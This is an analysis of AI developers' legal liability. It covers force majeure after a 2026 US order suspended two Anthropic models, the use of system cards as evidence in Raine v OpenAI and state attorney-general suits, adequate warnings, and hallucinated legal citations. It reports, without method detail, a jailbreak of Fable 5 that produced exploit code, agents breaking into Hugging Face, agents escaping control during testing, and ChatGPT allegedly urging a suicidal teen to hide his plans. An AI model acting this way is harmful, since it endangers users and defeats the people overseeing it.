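| Why the agent stopped working | Would a typical clause excuse the supplier? |
|---|---|
| An earthquake destroys its data centre | Probably, if it had reasonable backups |
| Its own software update fails | No |
| It signs up more customers than its servers can handle | No |
| Hackers attack its servers | Only if its security was reasonable |
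| The company that provides its model has an outage | Only if it could not have arranged a substitute |

The last row matters most to application builders. In *Watson*, the drug company had promised to remain fully liable even if another company made the medicine. A builder that makes a similar promise can't simply blame the model's developer. Gulf Oil could have drawn on other gas reserves while its main pipelines were under repair, and the court expected it to. Likewise, a builder that can switch to a second model within an hour would struggle to justify a two-day outage.

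A promise about availability may also limit the excuse. A builder that guarantees the agent will work 99.5% of the time has allowed itself 3.6 hours of interruptions in a 30-day month. The customer can argue that this allowance was meant for ordinary outages and that the force majeure clause covers only extraordinary ones. The builder should therefore state whether a failure at its model provider counts towards the 3.6 hours.

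### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

Three days later, Anthropic received an order requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. It took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude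 Mythos 5* (2026) notes that the company's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same exploit code.

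The government did not publish its order or its reasons, so this account comes mostly from one side. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), relying on public reporting, describes the bypass in more alarming terms, as unlocking the model's ability to find previously unknown vulnerabilities and write working attack code.

In negligence terms, Anthropic foresaw this kind of failure but apparently not this instance. By its own account, it warned at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards, was probably impossible. It also expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities, though thousands of hours of testing had not produced one. It does not appear to have known about the Amazon researchers' particular method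 before the government became involved.

On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block the reported method. It blocks the method in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the department lifted the controls on 30 June (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 came back the next day, after nearly three weeks.

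### A customer's claim against Anthropic

If an American software company with only American staff had built a product on Fable 5 and lost sales while the model was unavailable, it would have to bring its claim before an arbitrator in San Francisco, under California law. The force majeure clause in Anthropic's commercial terms lists no specific events. It excuses a party's delay or failure to perform "to the extent caused by circumstances beyond its reasonable control".

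The customer would first argue that the event was foreseeable, because Ainsworth and the *Watson* judge read California law as limiting such general words to unforeseen events. Anthropic had predicted that people would find jailbreaks. It knew the underlying model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and it had been working with the government on an executive order about AI security, issued on 2 June. Orders of this general type were also familiar. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had fairly regularly sent American chip companies private letters requiring licences for particular exports.

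Anthropic would reply that predicting a jailbreak is different from predicting a worldwide ban on foreign users. According to Mayer Brown, the department had consistently held that remote access to software was not an export, and it had never treated an AI model as controlled technology. In *Watson*, the FDA used a power spelled out in the settlement, which both companies had read. Anthropic had no comparable warning of this order, so it has the stronger case on foreseeability against customers who signed before June.

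The customer has a better argument on causation. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown. It covered foreign nationals, and this customer had none. Under the words "to the extent caused", the arbitrator could separate the loss caused by the order from the loss caused by Anthropic's lack of nationality checks.

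Anthropic could answer that it had no time to build such checks, and that each mistake would have broken the law. It could also cite *Eastern Air Lines*, where Ainsworth held that a company may give way to real government pressure, even if it is informal, and that the company's good faith matters more than whether a court later finds the government's action lawful. Another Fable 5 customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's legal powers. Under Ainsworth's approach, a win for Legion would not by itself take away Anthropic's excuse.

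That answer is very strong for the first weekend but weaker for the third week. Anthropic could perhaps have restored access for business customers that proved the nationality of their staff, though it would have had to trust them to keep everyone else out. An arbitrator would want evidence of which options Anthropic considered and how long each would have taken.

The customer would also say that the safeguards were within Anthropic's control, and that a company able to block the method in under three weeks could have blocked it before release. Anthropic's best reply is that nobody can train a classifier against an undiscovered method. It could add that no developer knows how to make a model immune to jailbreaks. This helps Anthropic on the question of control, but it is also evidence that jailbreaks were foreseeable.

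The case would be close if the arbitrator had only the force majeure clause, but other terms make it much easier for Anthropic. Anthropic supplies its services "as available" and does not promise uninterrupted use. It may suspend all or part of them, without liability for the consequences, if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits it from providing them to the customer or that providing them would materially increase its costs. The customer would object that no law prohibited serving an all-American company, but Anthropic could rely on the cost of checking every user's nationality. It could also argue that it had promised access to its services generally, not to Fable 5, and that Opus 4.8 was working throughout. The customer would probably lose, and even if it won, the limits on damages would leave it little for lost sales.

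A British customer would have an even weaker claim. Most of its staff would be foreign nationals under the order, so it could not argue that the shutdown went further than the order required. Irish law governs its contract, and Irish courts generally follow the English approach, under which the clause's general words would probably cover foreseeable events too.

An application builder that sold a product based on Fable 5 would have to rely on its own customer contract. If that contract promised a working product, the builder had to try Opus 4.8 or another model. Greenberg Traurig warns that a company may need to repeat its validation and review its data-handling rules before switching. The force majeure clause might therefore excuse an interruption of a few days, but probably not one of nearly three weeks.

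A supplier that signs a contract now can hardly call a sudden government restriction on a model unforeseeable. If it wants an excuse that will hold up under American law, its force majeure clause should name orders restricting access to a model and state whether the supplier may withdraw the model from customers the order does not cover.

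## How can published evaluations be used against a developer?

A system card describes a model's faults in the developer's own words, and anyone can download it. Lawyers who sue AI companies have begun to quote these documents. A card can help a claimant prove what the developer knew, show that a safer version was possible, argue for punitive damages, or show that the developer misled people. These points are hard to prove in an ordinary accident case, so there is a strong argument that publishing raises a developer's liability.

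### From the complaint to the verdict

Suppose the warehouse worker injured after the stock agent's error sues the developer in US federal court. Before the worker can demand the developer's internal documents, the complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, or the judge will dismiss it. The worker knows from the accident only that a record was wrong, but can use the system card to state that the developer had measured this error and sold the agent anyway.

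The card is also easy to use at trial. The hearsay rule generally excludes out-of-court statements, but not a party's own statements when the opponent offers them. The developer can't plausibly deny that it knew about the flaw by the publication date.

Many cards also compare a model with and without a safeguard. In OpenAI's workplace tests, for example, the confirmation policy prevented most of GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions. Someone harmed by an agent running without that policy could cite the comparison as evidence that a safer configuration existed and worked. Because OpenAI supplies the policy by default, the comparison would be stronger evidence against a deployer that had switched it off than against OpenAI.

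In California, a claimant who wants punitive damages needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes consciously disregarding other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, the claimant must connect that disregard to an officer, director or managing agent. An engineer's worried message may not be enough, but a card that executives approved before release is good evidence of what they knew. The developer would answer that publishing its failure rates shows concern for safety, but that answer is weak if the card describes a serious danger that the company could have fixed cheaply and didn't, as when Ford put off repairs to the Pinto.

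Claimants can also use what a system card omits. In one suit against OpenAI, a woman who says a ChatGPT user threatened to kill her alleges that the company has an internal flag for "Mass Casualty Weapons" that none of its system cards mention. She argues that the flag suggests a widespread problem. The inference is weak, because a careful company would watch for catastrophic misuse even if it were rare.

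### When a card overstates safety

A developer that understates a flaw risks a more expensive claim. Suppose the stock agent's developer found one wrong record in 1,000 sessions but published a rate of one in 10,000, and the retailer bought the agent because of that figure. In England, the retailer could sue for deceit if the developer made the false statement knowingly or recklessly. In *Doyle v Olby* (1969), the Court of Appeal held that a victim of fraud can recover all the loss the fraud directly caused, even if it was unforeseeable.

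The loss of the $900,000 hotel deal was too remote for a claim in contract. In a claim for deceit, the retailer could recover that loss by proving that it would have kept the deal if it had never bought the agent. The liability cap would not protect the developer, because English courts don't let a company exclude liability for its own fraud.

Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a customer who signed a contract because of the other party's false statement doesn't have to prove dishonesty. The party that made the statement must pay damages unless it proves it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true. In *Royscot Trust v Rogerson* (1991), the Court of Appeal allowed the same generous damages under the Act as for fraud, though judges have since criticised the decision. A developer that ran 1,000 sessions, saw no errors and advertised the agent as error-free would risk liability,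 because a test that short would usually miss the flaw.

Most customers never read a system card, so they can't claim to have relied on one. They may still have relied on implied representations about how the provider developed or tested the tool. A&O Shearman report the UKJT's view that a provider can make such representations even if it disclaims any review of its chatbot's answers.

An accurate figure can also mislead if readers don't know how the developer obtained it. Adam Raine's parents accuse OpenAI of this.

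### Raine v OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and killed himself on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI in August. In their amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, became his closest confidant, discussed methods of suicide with him and urged him to hide his intentions from his family.

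The plaintiffs allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict product liability and negligence. They also bring claims for wrongful death and under California's Unfair Competition Law. Other families have structured their suits the same way, and the complaint in *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026) lists the same seven claims.

OpenAI published the GPT-5 system card on 7 August 2025, nearly four months after Adam died and 19 days before his parents sued. According to the Raines, the card reported that GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly in 100% of single-message tests, but in only 73.5% of tests that used conversations with several messages on each side. They argue that OpenAI designed GPT-4o for long conversations but tested it almost entirely on isolated prompts, creating an "illusion of perfect safety scores".

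The two figures are weaker evidence than the Raines suggest. OpenAI says in later system cards that it built its multi-turn benchmarks around cases its models were handling badly, and that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Part of the drop from 100% to 73.5% may therefore come from harder questions rather than longer conversations. The test conversations were also probably much shorter than Adam's. The Raines say he was having more than 300 chats a day by April.

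The date is a bigger problem, because a score published in August can't by itself prove what OpenAI knew in April. The score is better evidence of constructive knowledge, meaning what OpenAI should have known. OpenAI evidently could write a multi-turn test, and people had been holding long conversations with ChatGPT since 2022. A reasonable developer would arguably have run such a test before releasing GPT-4o in May 2024.

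The Raines' best public evidence of actual knowledge is a post that OpenAI published on the day they sued. In it, the company wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions, where parts of the model's safety training may degrade. A spokesperson repeated the point the next day, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. OpenAI didn't say when it had learned this, but its internal records may show when, and the post gives the Raines a good reason to ask for them.

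Older publications may help the family more, because they predate Adam's death. Under OpenAI's 2022 guidelines, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse requests for content that encourages self-harm. In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced those guidelines with the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Under the Spec, ChatGPT was to give users with mental health problems a space to feel heard, point them to support, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI left self-harm out of its list of disallowed content and covered it in a section on risky situations instead.

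The Raines can present outright refusal as a safer design that OpenAI had already used. OpenAI could reply that ending the conversation may leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to, and that the February version still told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm.

The family also has evidence about Adam himself, which a system card could not contain. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but scored the last photograph he sent zero for risk. The flags support a claim that OpenAI should have stepped in, and the zero score supports a claim that its detection was defective.

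In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It said the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. It also relied on its terms, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission, and blamed misuse that it called unforeseeable.

OpenAI's tests undermine that last argument, because a company that scores its models on requests for self-harm instructions expects some users to make them. OpenAI's arguments about causation are stronger. A model that fails one test in four may still not have caused a particular death, so the jury would have to examine the conversations.

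No court had ruled on the merits of the Raines' claims by early December 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that also represents the Raines, helped file four more similar suits in San Francisco on 14 October. The group expects the suits to join the coordinated proceeding there.

### Later fixes and later tests

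Because the GPT-5 card came out after Adam's death, OpenAI may object to the jury seeing it. American courts often exclude evidence that a defendant made its product safer after an accident. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant can't use such a change to prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning. The rule exists because an improvement doesn't show that the earlier conduct was careless, and because companies might hesitate to make repairs if juries treated them as admissions of fault. The claimant may still use the change to prove that a safer design was feasible, but only if the defendant disputes that.

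California's rule is narrower. Section 1151 of its Evidence Code covers only "negligence or culpable conduct", and the state's highest court held in *Ault v International Harvester* (1974) that it doesn't apply to strict liability. Ault was injured when an off-road vehicle plunged into a canyon. He blamed its aluminium gearbox, which the manufacturer switched to malleable iron three years after the accident. The court allowed the jury to hear about the switch, reasoning that a mass producer wouldn't risk many more lawsuits by leaving a defect in all its vehicles just to keep evidence of a fix out of court.

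The Raines sued in a California state court, so they can probably use the safeguards OpenAI added later as evidence for their strict liability claims. The judge would tell the jury to ignore that evidence when considering negligence. The Tumbler Ridge families are in federal court, where Rule 407 would normally exclude evidence of those safeguards for both kinds of claim.

A test report differs from a remedial measure because measuring a failure doesn't make it less likely. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), a federal appeals court allowed as evidence a stress test the manufacturer ran after a crash. It reasoned that the remedial measure is what a company does to correct the flaws a test reveals. The federal appeals court that covers California treated a police force's internal investigation as a remedial measure in *Maddox v City of Los Angeles* (1986). Three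 years later, in a case about an air crash in Bali, it held that the rule covers only actual remedies, not the first steps towards finding out whether any are needed.

OpenAI's 73.5% score for GPT-4o is a test result, so a judge would probably admit it. A comparison between an old model and its replacement is harder to classify. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that clinicians had found 52% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The figure measures the old model but also describes the remedy, so a federal judge might let the jury hear how the old model performed but exclude the comparison.

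The claimant would then lose a useful argument about causation. If a safeguard prevents more than half of all bad answers, it would more likely than not have prevented any particular one, other things being equal. The 52% figure only just passes that threshold. It would also be weak evidence for the Raines, who would have to show that OpenAI could have built something similar before April 2025.

English courts have no equivalent rule excluding evidence of later precautions, but they don't treat those precautions as an admission of negligence either. In *Hart v Lancashire and Yorkshire Railway* (1869), Baron Bramwell rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". Judges, not juries, decide nearly all English negligence cases, so there is less reason to exclude the evidence.

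| Court | Can a later fix help prove carelessness? | Can it help prove a design defect? | Can the claimant use a later test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | No | No | Usually |
| California state | No | Yes | Probably |
| England | Yes, but it may carry little weight | Yes, but it may carry little weight | Yes |

The American rules exclude only measures that came after the claimant's injury. Anyone harmed by GPT-4o after 7 August 2025 could therefore use the GPT-5 card as direct evidence of what OpenAI already knew. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI took GPT-4o offline when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back for paying users after complaints from people who had formed an emotional connection with it. OpenAI would have to explain why it restored a model that it had just scored at 73.5%. The Raines would have a much easier case on knowledge if the card had been published before the harm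 in their case.

### The state attorneys general

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix describe the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety. The states cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to use more of its computing power for safety research, the age rating on its app, warnings from whistleblowers, and the company's admissions about the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Iowa has added a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents.

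That account doesn't include scores from system cards, so the states seem to rely much more on OpenAI's public assurances than on its published evaluations. One reason is that consumer protection laws generally let a state sue over statements likely to deceive the public, without proving that any particular person relied on them. Millions of people see an app's age rating, far more than read a system card.

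Eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that the harms were foreseeable and that the company misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Texas sued nine days later. It wants up to $10,000 for each violation and seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable (Smalley, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, 2026).

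A system card could still strengthen cases like these. In a suit filed in June, the Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's advertisements promote ChatGPT for running a business without disclosing that it can make mistakes. To prove the mistakes, Florida cites outside research, including an international study in which AI chatbots made errors in about 45% of their answers about world events. OpenAI could challenge that study's methods, but it would find it much harder to challenge its own card. A warning in the card also may not excuse an advertisement aimed at people who will never read the card.

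In *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed in November over the Hugging Face attack, the California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The state cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over nearly a decade to show that it foresaw the danger. It also argues that OpenAI misled people by assuring the public during those years that it monitored its models and tested them in secure conditions. A developer can avoid the charge of misleading people by describing its safeguards accurately, including the ones that don't work well.

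California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is true, the complaint's most damaging number came from the state's investigation rather than a system card.

### Unpublished tests and the social media trials

The main reply to the argument against publishing is that a developer learns about a flaw by testing for it, so keeping the results private doesn't reduce what it knows. American courts can order a party to hand over relevant documents, and English litigants must disclose documents that damage their own case. Communications with lawyers may be privileged, but ordinary test results usually aren't. A party that destroys evidence risks a penalty or an instruction that the jury may infer the evidence would have hurt its case. According to A&O Shearman, the UKJT expects that an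 English court could draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep records has left a gap in the evidence.

The 2026 trials over social media show how claimants can use research that a company kept to itself. In Los Angeles, a young woman argued that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. Her lawyers questioned Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, about Project Myst, an unpublished Meta survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents that found little connection between parental supervision and how well teenagers controlled their social media use. In March the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for misleading consumers about children's safety.

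In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended another trial and resolved claims by nearly every state, according to Fortune. The settlement doesn't establish that Meta broke the law. Meta's internal research reached court even though the company had kept it private, but it's unclear how much the research contributed to the two verdicts, because jurors also heard from executives, experts and the claimant.

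Keeping a bad result secret can make it more damaging in court. Court filings unsealed in 2025 describe Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and didn't publish the results. The company says the method was flawed, but claimants say it buried evidence of harm. Publishing an unwelcome result promptly at least avoids the accusation of concealment. OpenAI published GPT-4o's multi-turn score nearly 15 months after the model's release, so the Raines can use the score and also accuse the company of hiding the problem.

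The Raines will also want evidence that developers don't put in system cards. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, expects to show the jury that OpenAI's safety team objected to GPT-4o's release, Gizmodo reported.

However, a claimant with the power to demand documents may not get them. *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure* (Miller, 2026) reports that in June 2026 state attorneys general were seeking OpenAI's internal documents on consumer data and the safety of minors. By November the California Attorney General was complaining that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. An injured customer with one lawyer is likely to do worse than a state, and many customers would settle or give up before seeing any test results.

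Publishing therefore probably increases the number of claims more than it changes the developer's responsibility to each claimant. Suppose a flaw in the stock agent injures 50 warehouse workers. Five might find lawyers willing to fight for unpublished test records, while 20 might sue if the results were on the developer's website. The developer could pay four times as much after publishing, even though it was equally at fault towards all 50 either way. This is a financial reason not to publish, but a poor moral one, because the developer saves money at the expense of injured people who never learn that they have a claim.

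### Safety updates

The UKJT's view that safety updates may support a duty of care also gives developers a reason to leave flaws unfixed, and a system card that lists safety updates would make those updates easy to prove. A&O Shearman think the risks of withholding updates probably outweigh that reason.

Suppose the stock agent's errors cause $400,000 a year in injuries and damage to other people's property, and a cheap update would prevent 80% of those losses. If the developer releases the update and has to pay for every remaining loss, it pays $80,000. If it does nothing, it risks having to pay the full $400,000. Doing nothing is cheaper on average only if the chance of having to pay is below 20%. This comparison overstates the cost of updating, because a developer with a duty of care pays only for losses caused by its carelessness.

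The chance could be below 20% for a general-purpose developer, since the UKJT thinks such developers rarely owe a duty to strangers. If liability were the only consideration, some developers might therefore save money by leaving a flaw in place. Few would do so, because customers leave a supplier that doesn't fix its product. The court in *Ault* made the same point about car makers.

A developer that has published the flaw and built an update to fix it has even less reason to delay releasing the update. It could hardly claim ignorance of the risk, and a claimant could point to the finished update as a precaution the developer could have taken at almost no cost.

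## How far does publishing a model's flaws protect its developer?

In the United States, a manufacturer can be liable for an injury simply because it did not adequately warn of a danger, as Open Casebook's *Products Liability* explains. English courts often reach a similar result through negligence, because a supplier that knows of a hidden danger usually has to tell the people at risk. Publishing a model's flaws gives its developer an answer to such claims that it would not have if it hid them.

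Publishing can also help a developer whose customers were better placed to prevent the harm. A retailer that knows the AI agent managing its stock sometimes overwrites records but keeps no backup is partly to blame for what it loses. A lawyer who knows that chatbots invent cases has to check the cases a chatbot cites. Readers have less reason to believe an answer that comes with a warning, and a jury may think better of a company that measures and reports its failures. These arguments are much stronger if the warning reached somebody who could act on it.

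### What makes a warning adequate

A warning should reach the person at risk, describe the danger specifically and be easy to notice. In *Spruill v Boyle-Midway* (1962), an infant died after drinking furniture polish. The fire warning on the label was conspicuous, but the warning that swallowing the polish might be harmful was in small print among the directions. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict against the makers because a jury could reasonably find the second warning too hard to notice and too mild for a liquid that could kill a child.

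People must also be able to act on the warning. In *Roles v Nathan* (1963), an English case about dangerous premises, Lord Denning imagined a rotten footbridge that was the only way in. A notice calling the bridge dangerous would not protect the owner, because visitors would have to cross it anyway. If there were also a sound bridge upstream, a notice directing visitors to it would protect the owner. Similarly, an instruction to check a chatbot's answers helps only users who have another source to check them against.

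Developers can't be sure in advance that a warning is adequate. According to FindLaw's *Legally Adequate Warning Labels*, there are no objective criteria and the question usually goes to a jury, which often infers from the injury that the warning was inadequate. Adding a warning costs almost nothing, so a claimant can nearly always suggest another one, but Open Casebook notes that too many can confuse people or make them stop paying attention.

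In a failure-to-warn claim, the claimant also has to show that a better warning would have prevented the injury. Some courts presume that people would have followed an adequate warning (the "heeding presumption"). ALFA International's *Are My Warnings Enough?* (2022), written for defence lawyers, counts 16 American states that expressly recognise it. Without the presumption, a developer could argue that a customer who never reads documents would have ignored a better warning too. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor, argues in *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation* that sellers would then have too little reason to warn about risks they can't remove.

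### Three people and one system card

A consumer who uses a chatbot to plan a trip will almost certainly never open its system card, which details the mistakes the model makes and when. The warning they do see is usually a line near the text box stating that the model can make mistakes, without specifying which ones or when. If a model becomes less reliable in long conversations, the developer would warn consumers much better by displaying a message during those conversations.

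A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). The airline's website chatbot had given a customer the wrong rules for a bereavement fare, and the airline pointed out that the correct rules were elsewhere on the site. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another, and ordered a partial refund. The small-claims decision does not bind courts in England or the US, but its reasoning is sensible and would apply even more strongly to a technical report on a developer's website.

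A business customer, by contrast, can employ people who understand failure rates, and it often vets suppliers before it buys. A model card that states how often and under what conditions an agent overwrites records is specific enough to be useful to such a customer. The developer should still point the customer to the relevant page, because a serious flaw disclosed on page 200 may be no easier to find than the small print on the furniture polish.

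A bystander does not see what the developer publishes. The warehouse worker crushed by a pallet has no reason to know which model edits the stock records, let alone to read about its flaws. The developer can warn the worker only through the retailer, so the legal question is when a warning to someone else is enough.

### Customers who already know

A supplier usually doesn't have to warn experts about dangers that are common knowledge in their trade. American lawyers call this the sophisticated-user rule. In *Johnson v American Standard* (2008), a trained air-conditioning technician said the manufacturer should have warned him that heating a refrigerant could produce a toxic gas. California's highest court ruled against him because technicians with his training could reasonably be expected to know about the danger. In *Roles v Nathan*, the English Court of Appeal similarly held that occupiers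 could expect chimney sweeps to guard against fumes from flues. The two sweeps who died in that case had also received repeated warnings.

The learned-intermediary rule applies when a supplier warns an expert who stands between it and the person at risk. For example, a drug company normally warns doctors, who then advise their patients. In the English case *Holmes v Ashford* (1950), the makers of a hair dye had warned hairdressers that it could harm some people's skin and told them to test it first. A hairdresser ignored the warning and a customer developed dermatitis. The makers were not liable, because they had given the hairdresser enough information to protect customers.

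The American Law Institute's *The Institute in the Courts* (2022) summarises *Feasel v. Tracker Marine* (2021), in which Utah's highest court considered how far the rule extends. A fishing boat threw out its driver and a passenger. The driver wasn't wearing the cord that stops the engine, so the empty boat circled and its propeller hit the passenger at least three times. The manufacturers argued that they had warned the boat's buyer and could rely on him to warn passengers.

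The court held that the manufacturers owed the passenger a duty to warn, but that they might satisfy it by warning an intermediary if doing so was reasonable. The factors it listed for judging reasonableness were the gravity of the risk, the chance that the intermediary would pass the warning on, and whether a direct warning was practical. A learned intermediary must be a sophisticated party or know as much as the supplier. Employers are good candidates because they can be expected to warn their staff.

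An application builder that tests models professionally could well qualify as a learned intermediary. A small retailer probably wouldn't, because reading a failure rate doesn't give it the developer's understanding of how the agent fails. A retailer that receives clear instructions has a better claim to qualify, and as the warehouse worker's employer it is well placed to protect the worker. The developer would still have to show that it was reasonable to expect the retailer to realize that a database error could make a pallet fall.

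Under English law, responsibility can extend beyond the professional. A&O Shearman describe the UKJT's example of a hospital trust that uses another company's diagnostic AI. The trust could be liable to a patient for a fault in the tool even if it took all reasonable steps, because it can't delegate its duty to keep patients safe. It would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. A warning from the developer could affect how the two divide the compensation without changing how much the patient receives.

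### Lawyers and invented cases

The known AI flaw that courts have dealt with most often is the invention of cases, which lawyers have then cited. In *Mata v Avianca* (2023), lawyers for an injured airline passenger filed a brief with six judicial opinions invented by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers said he hadn't known that it could make cases up. A federal judge in New York fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) says the sanctions depended on the lawyers continuing to vouch for the cases after others had questioned them.

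Two years later, ignorance was a much weaker excuse. In the High Court case *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a barrister representing a homeless man cited five non-existent cases. When the council's solicitor asked about them, the man's lawyers replied with an email the barrister had drafted, in which she dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each and referred the matter to their regulators. The barrister denied using AI tools, though she later accepted that she might have relied on AI-generated search summaries without realising it.

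The High Court then considered the case together with another, in which a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research. It found that the risks of using AI for legal research were "now well known", and pointed to warnings that the barristers' and solicitors' professional bodies had issued in 2023 and 2024. Lawyers must therefore check AI research against authoritative sources, even when somebody else has done the research for them. The court compared this duty to a lawyer's responsibility when relying on a trainee's work.

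The decision fits *Roe v Minister of Health*, where publication of a danger changed what a hospital ought to have known. American authorities have taken a similar approach. The American Bar Association told lawyers in 2024 to understand the limits of generative AI before using it for clients. Restrepo and colleagues cite sanctions for unchecked citations in *Coomer v Lindell*, where a judge found nearly thirty defective citations, and in *Fletcher v Experian*, a 2026 federal appeals court decision. They add that courts have sometimes declined to punish lawyers who didn't act in bad faith.

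Restrepo and colleagues also offer a technical argument that invented cases are foreseeable. They simulated one simplified attention head, a component that weighs earlier text when a model chooses what comes next. The simulation produced six correct pieces of legal analysis and then switched to an invented case. They argue that a run of good work makes lawyers relax just before the mistake, so spot checks aren't enough. The result depends on numbers they assigned to each type of content, so it doesn't show that real models switch at a predictable point, but their advice to check every citation is still sound.

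These decisions concern what lawyers owe to courts, and none considered whether the developer was liable. A client who lost a case would naturally sue the lawyer. If the lawyer then tried to recover the loss from the developer, the developer could answer that the whole profession knew about the flaw. That defense would be strong for a general chatbot, but a company that advertised a legal research tool as free from invented cases would have trouble blaming customers for relying on that claim.

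### Walters v OpenAI

Warnings helped OpenAI defeat a defamation claim in *Walters v OpenAI*. Mark Walters is an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, and it produced a false summary that said Walters was accused of embezzlement. ABA Journal reports that Riehl found out within about an hour and a half that this was untrue, and never published it.

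*What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) explains that the Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three independent grounds. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he couldn't prove any recoverable damages.

On the first ground, the judge relied on OpenAI's general disclaimers and on what happened in the conversation. According to AEI, an American think tank, ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it couldn't open his link to the lawsuit and had no information about the period when the claimants filed it. These warnings were specific and appeared when he needed them. The decision therefore supports the idea that warnings inside a product protect a developer much more strongly than the idea that a system card on a website does.

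Walters tried to use the disclaimers as evidence against OpenAI. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* quotes his argument that it was hard to imagine a defendant showing "more awareness that it was circulating false information". He also argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would make things up.

In Walters's defamation suit against OpenAI, the judge reasoned that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake (Goldman, 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). Otherwise a developer would be liable for every error, however careful it had been. Because Walters was a public figure, he also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. General knowledge that a model sometimes invents facts was not enough. Courts take a broader view of knowledge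 in personal injury cases.

Walters had a weak case for other reasons. He gave no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, did not rebut OpenAI's expert, and admitted that he had suffered no actual damage. Goldman, a law professor who thought the claim should never have been brought, sees only limited lessons in the result.

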